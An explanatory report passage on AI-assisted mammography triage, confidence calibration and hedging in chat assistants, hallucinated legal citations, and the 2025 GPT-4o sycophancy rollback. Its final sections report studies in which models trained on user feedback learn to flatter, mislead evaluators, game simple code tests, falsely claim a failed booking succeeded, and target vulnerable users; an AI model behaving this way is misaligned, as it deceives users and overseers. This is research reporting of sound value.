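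The count of missed cancers needs caution because it comes from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that sells the software. It implies that the AI workflow found 43 more cancers, whereas the detection rates imply about 31, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It reports that 91% of the cancers missed by the AI workflow had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably subtle. The company also points out that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader.

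### Setting the threshold

A programme that wants to leave some scans unread has to choose a cut-off score. In the simplest design, it would leave every scan up to that score unread and have each of the others read twice. Lång and colleagues published the number of women and detected cancers at each score for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group, so we can estimate how many cancers each cut-off would miss. Radiologists found 61 cancers per 10,000 women in that group.

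| Scores left unread | Scans nobody reads | Readings still needed | Cancers lost, of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 6,050 | 7,900 | 1 |
| 1 to 7 | 7,620 | 4,760 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 8 | 8,400 | 3,200 | 3.25 |
| 1 to 9 | 9,200 | 1,600 | 9 |

Leaving scores 1 to 7 unread saves 15,240 readings and misses 1.5 cancers. Adding score 8 saves another 1,560 readings and misses 1.75 more cancers. Adding score 9 saves another 1,600 readings but misses 5.75 more cancers. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, the programme saves about 200 hours for each cancer missed at scores 1 to 7, 18 hours at score 8 and less than 6 hours at score 9. The deferral rule then sets the threshold where the time saved is no longer worth the cancers missed.

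MASAI's rule is a compromise that gives one reading to scans scored 1 to 9 and two to scans scored 10, which takes about 10,800 readings per 10,000 women. It saves fewer readings than leaving some scans unread, but it loses only the cancers that the single reader overlooks and a second would have caught.

The table probably understates the losses because it includes only the cancers that readers found. Each scan scored 1 to 9 had just one reader, who had already seen that the score wasn't in the top group. At scores 1 to 7, readers detected one cancer in about 5,000 scans, which made reading them a harder version of the vigilance task that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain.

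Of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A programme that leaves low-scoring scans unread would need another way to follow up on the symptoms women report.

Programmes can also use a threshold to select scans for an extra reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which software picked out scans for an additional human check after routine reading. The live setting flagged 1,345 scans and led to 11 more cancer diagnoses. In a simulation, a stricter setting flagged 896 scans, including 10 of the 11 cancers. The live setting therefore needed 449 more checks to find one more cancer.

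No cut-off helps much with cancers that the software also misses. In Norway's screening programme, 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found scored 10, but only 40.0% of interval cancers did, according to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*. For women whose scans look clear but whose risk score is high, a better test may be more useful than another reader. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered some of these women an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that those who had one were more than five times less likely to experience an "early detection failure".

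Counting readings alone can also exaggerate the savings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that replacing the second reader with software at two centres halved the number of readings. But the software disagreed with the remaining radiologist more often than a human colleague had, so the number of arbitrations to settle disagreements rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time still fell by 40%. MASAI did not have this problem, because about 4% of scans went to a consensus meeting in both groups.

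A threshold can also select a different share of scans in use than it did when the designer set it. ScreenPoint Medical had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in MASAI 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software on new cases at 12 sites, the scores had shifted from those in the older data and the thresholds needed recalibrating. A programme that doesn't recalibrate could send its radiologists far more scans than it has staff for, or leave far more unread than it intended.

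### What random assignment adds

In MASAI, a computer assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or standard double reading after staff had taken her mammogram. Neither the woman nor her radiologist could influence the assignment, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the standard group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of false positives was almost identical, at 772 and 765.

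The trial's main question was whether the AI group would have more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to accept the AI workflow if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result just met that standard. This supports the conclusion that halving the readings didn't make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented any, because the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

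Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which was 338 out of about 420 with AI and 262 out of about 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found, as there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm.

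Some evidence suggests that the AI didn't cause a lot of overdiagnosis. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which haven't grown into the surrounding tissue and may never do so, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade ones. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because there should be fewer cancers left to find if the AI found them early.

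Randomisation supports a conclusion about the whole workflow but not about its separate parts, because the AI group had scores, marks around suspicious regions and a different allocation of readers all at once. The marks may account for most of the extra detection and the routing for most of the saved time, but a trial with two groups can't confirm that. MASAI also used one brand of mammography machine, one AI program and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one hospital. Broader evidence may come from a trial launched in England in November 2026, which is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

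PRAIM was broader, with 12 screening sites and machines from five manufacturers, but its radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. They could already see the "normal" tag when they chose. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's program and switched to their usual one for the rest, because Vara's lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult scans and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans.

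Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for which radiologists had read a scan and whether the software had called it normal, giving the most weight to scans that could easily have gone into either group. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. After adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers and 37.4 recalls, against 5.7 and 38.3. PRAIM's finding that AI didn't increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical adjustment. The researchers tested the adjustment on a sham intervention and correctly found almost no effect, which is reassuring, but it can't correct for unrecorded reasons why a scan ended up in one group rather than the other.

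PRAIM shows that many different clinics could use the software in routine work, and that radiologists who received its alerts found cancers in scans they had been about to clear. It is weaker evidence of how much the software improves detection. In situ cancers made up more than half of the adjusted increase in detection, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry than in MASAI.

The PRAIM team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would have been almost as high as with AI and two readers. When Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a similar workflow in Córdoba, recalls rose. The two studies used different software and different AI support for reading the remaining scans, so their results don't contradict each other, but a programme shouldn't count on the simulated reductions.

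### Learning when to defer

PRAIM's design came from a study by Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022), some of them at Vara, in which the software decided only the cases it was sure about. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* explains that the system refers a scan to a radiologist when it is not certain enough to rule out a suspicious finding. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results on past scans.

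| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software decides clear cases, radiologist reads the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination did better than either alone. This can happen when the software is very accurate on the cases it keeps and the radiologist is better on those it passes on. A system can therefore be useful even if it is worse than the people it assists, provided it can identify the cases it gets right. Because the study used past scans, it couldn't show how radiologists would change their behaviour once the easy cases were removed from their worklists.

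Machine-learning researchers have developed a method called learning to defer, in which a system hands a case to a person only when the person is more likely to be right. The system learns when to do this from past cases that include the correct answer, its own prediction and a human's decision. A system that defers whenever its own confidence is low does not account for how accurate the person is likely to be.

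Suppose the software correctly reads 80% of scans with one type of faint shadow, and radiologists correctly read 70%. A confidence rule might send those scans to a radiologist because 80% is low, but a system that has learned when to defer would keep them. If the software correctly reads 95% of scans with another type and radiologists 99%, the system would send those to a radiologist despite the software's high confidence. In the cost rule for deferral, this means estimating the reviewer's error rate for each type of case instead of using one average.

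Screening archives suit this method unusually well because they record two radiologists' decisions and, eventually, whether the patient had cancer. But the learned rule depends on those radiologists continuing to perform as they did before, and they may not, since wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced readers. PRAIM, MASAI and the Córdoba trial all used a simpler method, routing scans by the software's score.

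### Why routing works in screening

Routing needs a score that ranks cases well. In Lång and colleagues' data, the 7.2% of scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the detected cancers. Leaving scores 1 to 7 unread, which made up 76% of scans, would have missed 1.5 of the 61 cancers per 10,000 women. If the score had been no better than chance, leaving that many scans unread would have missed about 46. Before choosing a threshold, a designer should draw up the same kind of table for their own system, because no threshold will help if the errors are spread evenly across the scores.

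The task is also narrow. Each examination has a few standard images, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman. Every uncertain case can go to the same kind of specialist, who already knows how to handle it. An AI scribe can get a note wrong in many unrelated ways, so a single score for the whole note would be much less help to a doctor deciding what to check.

Screening programmes also learn later whether a scan was read correctly. A biopsy confirms or rules out cancer after a recall, and a cancer registry reveals many of the cases that screening missed. The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they linked their records to such a registry. A clinic that uses a scribe has no such record of symptoms missing from its notes.

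This confirmation is slow, and for unread scans nothing quicker can replace it. Radiologists checking a random 1,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 would find 0.2 cancers on average, so they could miss even a serious fault in the software. The fault would eventually show up in registry data, but MASAI's researchers had to wait at least two years for data on interval cancers, and software changes faster than that. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms to run each new version on scans with known outcomes.

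## Chat assistants that say how sure they are

Mammography software scores every scan, and a screening programme can later compare those scores with diagnoses. A chat assistant instead answers questions on any subject in prose, usually for one person with no second reader. Its designer has to get a measure of confidence from the model and express it so that users check the answers most likely to be wrong.

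### Where to find a model's confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can look up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. The probability of the chosen letter then serves as the model's confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models were well calibrated by this measure, although the result depended on the format of the questions.

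Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the same correct answer can take many forms, and the probability is divided among them. A low probability may mean only that the model could have worded the answer differently. To avoid this problem, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had a model answer trivia questions and then asked it whether each answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

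A developer without access to token probabilities can prompt the model for a confidence rating, which may be a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". This works in any chat window, but the model generates the rating as text, like the rest of its answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found stated confidence less accurate than token probabilities.

A developer can also repeat a question and see whether the answers agree, as researchers did with Whisper's transcripts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The different answers showed that it was guessing. Agreement is less informative, because a model can repeat a mistake. In ten attempts at counting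 the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered two or three, though there is only one. Two of those ten answers picked at random would match at least 44% of the time.

Comparing answers can still remove a lot of errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to a question were consistent, and the researchers withheld the answer if the model judged them inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited less, with wrong answers falling from about 30% to 20% and right ones from 37% to 34%. The method also takes more computation, since the model has to answer every question twice and then compare the answers.

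### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator groups answers by confidence and checks how many in each group are correct. These invented figures describe a model that has answered 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% | 15 points |

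The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|.

The model's expected calibration error is the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which comes to 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 points. A company that published the 500 answers in the 90% group without review would expect 50 wrong answers and get 125.

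The company could fix the calibration by relabelling the scores, showing users "75%" in place of the model's 90%, and so on for the other groups. This would reduce the calibration error on these data to zero, but the relabelled scores would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that ability, called discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This model scores about 0.63 both before and after relabelling.

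A designer needs both measures. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and labels every answer "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong is also perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence. They argue that withholding such answers is often better, especially when users ignore low-confidence warnings.

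### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, when the model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model learns spelling because its patterns recur throughout that text, but birthdays follow no pattern, and many appear only once, perhaps in an obituary.

The proof relates a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when classifying them as true or false. In the classification test, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and a statement is classified as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model is well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid answers, its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when classifying. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the model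 classifies them poorly and therefore often gets them wrong when writing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every fact in the data is correct.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that response zero points, the same as a wrong answer, and one point for a right answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could score "I don't know" lower than a helpful answer with factual errors.

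OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how this affects rankings. On the 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is

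p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. As in the deferral rule, the threshold should be higher when errors are more serious.

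In February 2026 the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. They were overconfident even when the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake.

The experiment also supports the argument about incentives. Withholding inconsistent answers lowered all four models' accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage developers from doing it, but raised their scores once the question stated the rule. However, the experiment used finished models and didn't train new ones under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of the problem scoring causes. People who use chatbots also rarely state a threshold, so a product's designer would have to choose one for them.

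### How often current models decline

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

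Scores have risen quickly since then. The table shows the most accurate model in April 2026, September and December. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the September figures from a later version of it, and the December figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

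| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The December figures come from a revised set of questions. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

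Most of the gain came from models getting more questions right, though they also became somewhat better at declining to answer. Of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% instead of declining. Fable 5.2, which had the best net score, did so for about 57%.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest in December, at 4%. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

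A newer model doesn't always decline more questions than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's tests and risks, the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Someone brainstorming might prefer this, but it would be worse for a pharmacist checking a dose.

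### What people infer from an answer

Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead people who see only its prose. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had a discrimination of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the system contained much of the information needed to spot doubtful answers, but participants never received it. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

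The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

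The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. The questions were difficult, and most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An assistant that marks an answer as uncertain should therefore offer a way to check it, such as a source or an office to call.

### When the assistant says it isn't sure

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how expressions of uncertainty affect decisions. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI system. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but". The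 researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which ones were wrong.

The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct. In the groups with an AI system, wrong answers in the first column are wrongful rejections and those in the second are overreliance.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
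| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedging with "I'm not sure" reduced overreliance by about 8 percentage points and increased wrongful rejection by 3, while "It's not clear" reduced overreliance by 15 points and increased wrongful rejection by 12. These comparisons were exploratory, so the difference between the phrases may not hold up. Across all eight questions, the "I'm not sure" group got 72.8% right, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. The "It's not clear" group got 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the group that saw no hedges.

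People with no AI system did best, at 74.2%, and finished faster than those whose system never hedged. Almost all of the people with no AI system searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those whose system never hedged. The researchers had deliberately built an assistant that was wrong half the time, so these results don't show that people are generally better off without one. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate system, an assistant that never hedged would give better results than people's own searches once it was right about 75% of the time.

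The "I'm not sure" group was also less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no hedges. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings could therefore inadvertently train it to stop hedging.

### Wording, numbers, highlights and general warnings

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for trivia answers introduced by different phrases. The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between the figures mean little.

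| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on answers with "I would answer it's" as often as on answers with "I'm fairly sure", even though the first phrase contains no claim about confidence. An assistant that leaves out its doubts therefore still sounds fairly confident. People relied so rarely on answers with "I'm not sure, maybe" that the phrase would be a bad choice for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A designer should test how people react to each phrase and then assign it to a matching range of the model's confidence.

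Numbers are more precise than phrases. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people were better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they were shown a system's confidence as a number. But they also cite evidence that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical uncertainty, and that many prefer words. A percentage also has to refer to something definite. "80%" is clear beside a yes-or-no answer, but beside a page of travel advice it could mean that 80% of the claims are right or that there is an 80% chance that the whole page has no errors.

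Highlighting suits long answers better because it shows which part to check. Researchers have tested it in code completion and in search, and Kim and colleagues consider the results promising, particularly when the confidence estimates are well calibrated. The highlights should track the chance that a claim is false, so highlighting every improbable token would not be enough. A programmer can choose almost any name for a variable, so each name may have a low probability even though none is wrong. An incorrect dosage copied from a popular website could have a high probability.

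A general warning, such as a notice under every reply that the assistant can make mistakes, is easy to add and requires no measure of confidence. Like MyCity's notice, it applies equally to right and wrong answers, so its discrimination is 0.5. Kim and colleagues didn't test such a warning, but we can use their results for "It's not clear" to roughly estimate the effect of putting one on every answer. This assumes that people would react to each hedge as they did in the experiment.

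| Answers that carry a hedge | Users' accuracy if the system is right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy if the system is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 88.6% |
| All | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| Only the wrong ones | 71.4% | 90.1% |

Hedging every answer helps a little when the system is wrong half the time, but does more harm than good when it is right 90% of the time, because it mostly leads people to reject correct answers. Users would probably learn to ignore a warning that never changes, which would limit the harm but also remove the benefit. As models improve, warnings need to become more selective.

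### Links and the cost of checking

A link to a source lets users check an answer without relying on the model's confidence, if they open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the questions but reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have misremembered, and others probably counted reading the titles as using the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title matched the answer, "I assumed it was the right answer".

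Often it is reasonable not to click. By the same reasoning as the deferral rule, checking is worth the trouble when

(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is now the user's estimate that the answer is right, L is still the cost of an error, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake would waste an hour and the user is 95% sure of the answer. The expected loss is three minutes, so a five-minute search through a long report isn't worthwhile, but a one-minute look at the relevant paragraph is. The designer can reduce c by linking to the exact passage and quoting it beside the claim. A well-placed hedge works on the other side of the inequality by lowering p. In the experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure" searched the internet more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones.

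The formula also shows why overconfident prose is harmful. If an answer sounds 95% certain but has only an 80% chance of being right, the user skips the five-minute search even though the expected loss from skipping it is twelve minutes.

An assistant can cite a real document on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact, and a user who checks only that the page exists will become more confident in a false answer. Adding search to a model doesn't reliably prevent this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring also rewards such systems for guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

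### Invented citations in court

Court filings are an unusually good test of whether people check a chat assistant's answers, because lawyers can quickly look up a case in a legal database and may be penalized for a false citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer in a New York federal court relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing decisions that didn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings, dates the ruling to 22 June 2023 and lists ten fabricated cases.

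Others kept doing the same despite the publicity. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database contained an estimated 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that analysed the database for risk managers.

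The total roughly tripled in less than ten months. More people were using the models for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for false citations, so the increase doesn't mean that the models became worse. The database also leaves out everyone who checked and removed the invented cases before filing, so it doesn't measure how common checking is. It does show that some people don't check even when checking is easy. In the formula, a lawyer who is certain that a case exists has p = 1, so even a one-minute search seems like a waste.

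Courts have started to require citation checks. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do much of the work of confirming that a case exists, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A legal assistant could run such a check before showing an answer and remove any citation that matches no real case. Lawyers could then spend their time confirming that the remaining cases support the argument, which takes longer because someone has to read them. The assistant could help by displaying the passage it relies on beside each claim.

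## A ChatGPT update that learned flattery from user feedback

Software can check a legal citation against a database, but most chatbot answers can't be checked this way. Companies therefore also learn from their users, who can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training on those ratings creates a feedback loop, in which reactions to a system's output change its later output. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and released a version so flattering that the company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

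According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when the facts or the users' own interests call for something else.

### Why OpenAI's tests let it through

After pretraining, OpenAI trains a model to imitate good example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring criteria include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

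The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and feedback. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. Its account doesn't include an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it can't show how much of the flattery they caused.

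| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, which compares two versions on real users | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Impressions from talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

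None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poor evidence because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions, though vague, didn't depend on the ratings.

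The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

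Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### How approval and correctness come apart

A thumbs-up records that a user approved of an answer. Users can miss a mistake and approve of a wrong answer, or dislike a correct one. Training on these ratings favours anything that raises approval, including changes that make the answers worse.

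Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users mark down the 40 errors they notice and approve of everything else. Approval is 96%, but only 90% of the answers are right. If the company uses the 960 approved answers as good examples, it trains the model on 60 errors that staff could not find by reading complaints.

The same blind spot affects which new version looks best.

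| Version | Wrong answers | Errors users notice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 40 | 96% |
| Fixes 50 errors that users miss | 50 | 40 | 96% |
| Fixes 20 errors that users notice | 80 | 20 | 98% |
| Makes 30 noticed errors convincing | 100 | 10 | 99% |

The last version ranks first if approval is the only measure, even though it makes as many errors as the current one and hides more of them from users. Halving the number of errors doesn't raise approval if users hadn't noticed the errors that were removed.

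A model learns flattery from user feedback when users mark down correct answers. Suppose 50 of the 900 correct answers contradict something the user believes, and users mark down 20 of those, leaving overall approval at 94%. A new version that agreed with the user in all 50 cases would raise approval to 96% but lower accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this widening gap with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people whether the models' answers were right. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program, and they were paid more for judging correctly.

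| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

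Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In programming, the researchers had chosen the two-test reward because people tend to check code with a few simple tests. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, whereas the untrained model's clearer attempt passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

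Users are in an even weaker position when they can't see what the system did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

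In another of their experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. Models trained in these ways often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy. Because another language model played the users, the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people.

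### How much flattery comes from ratings

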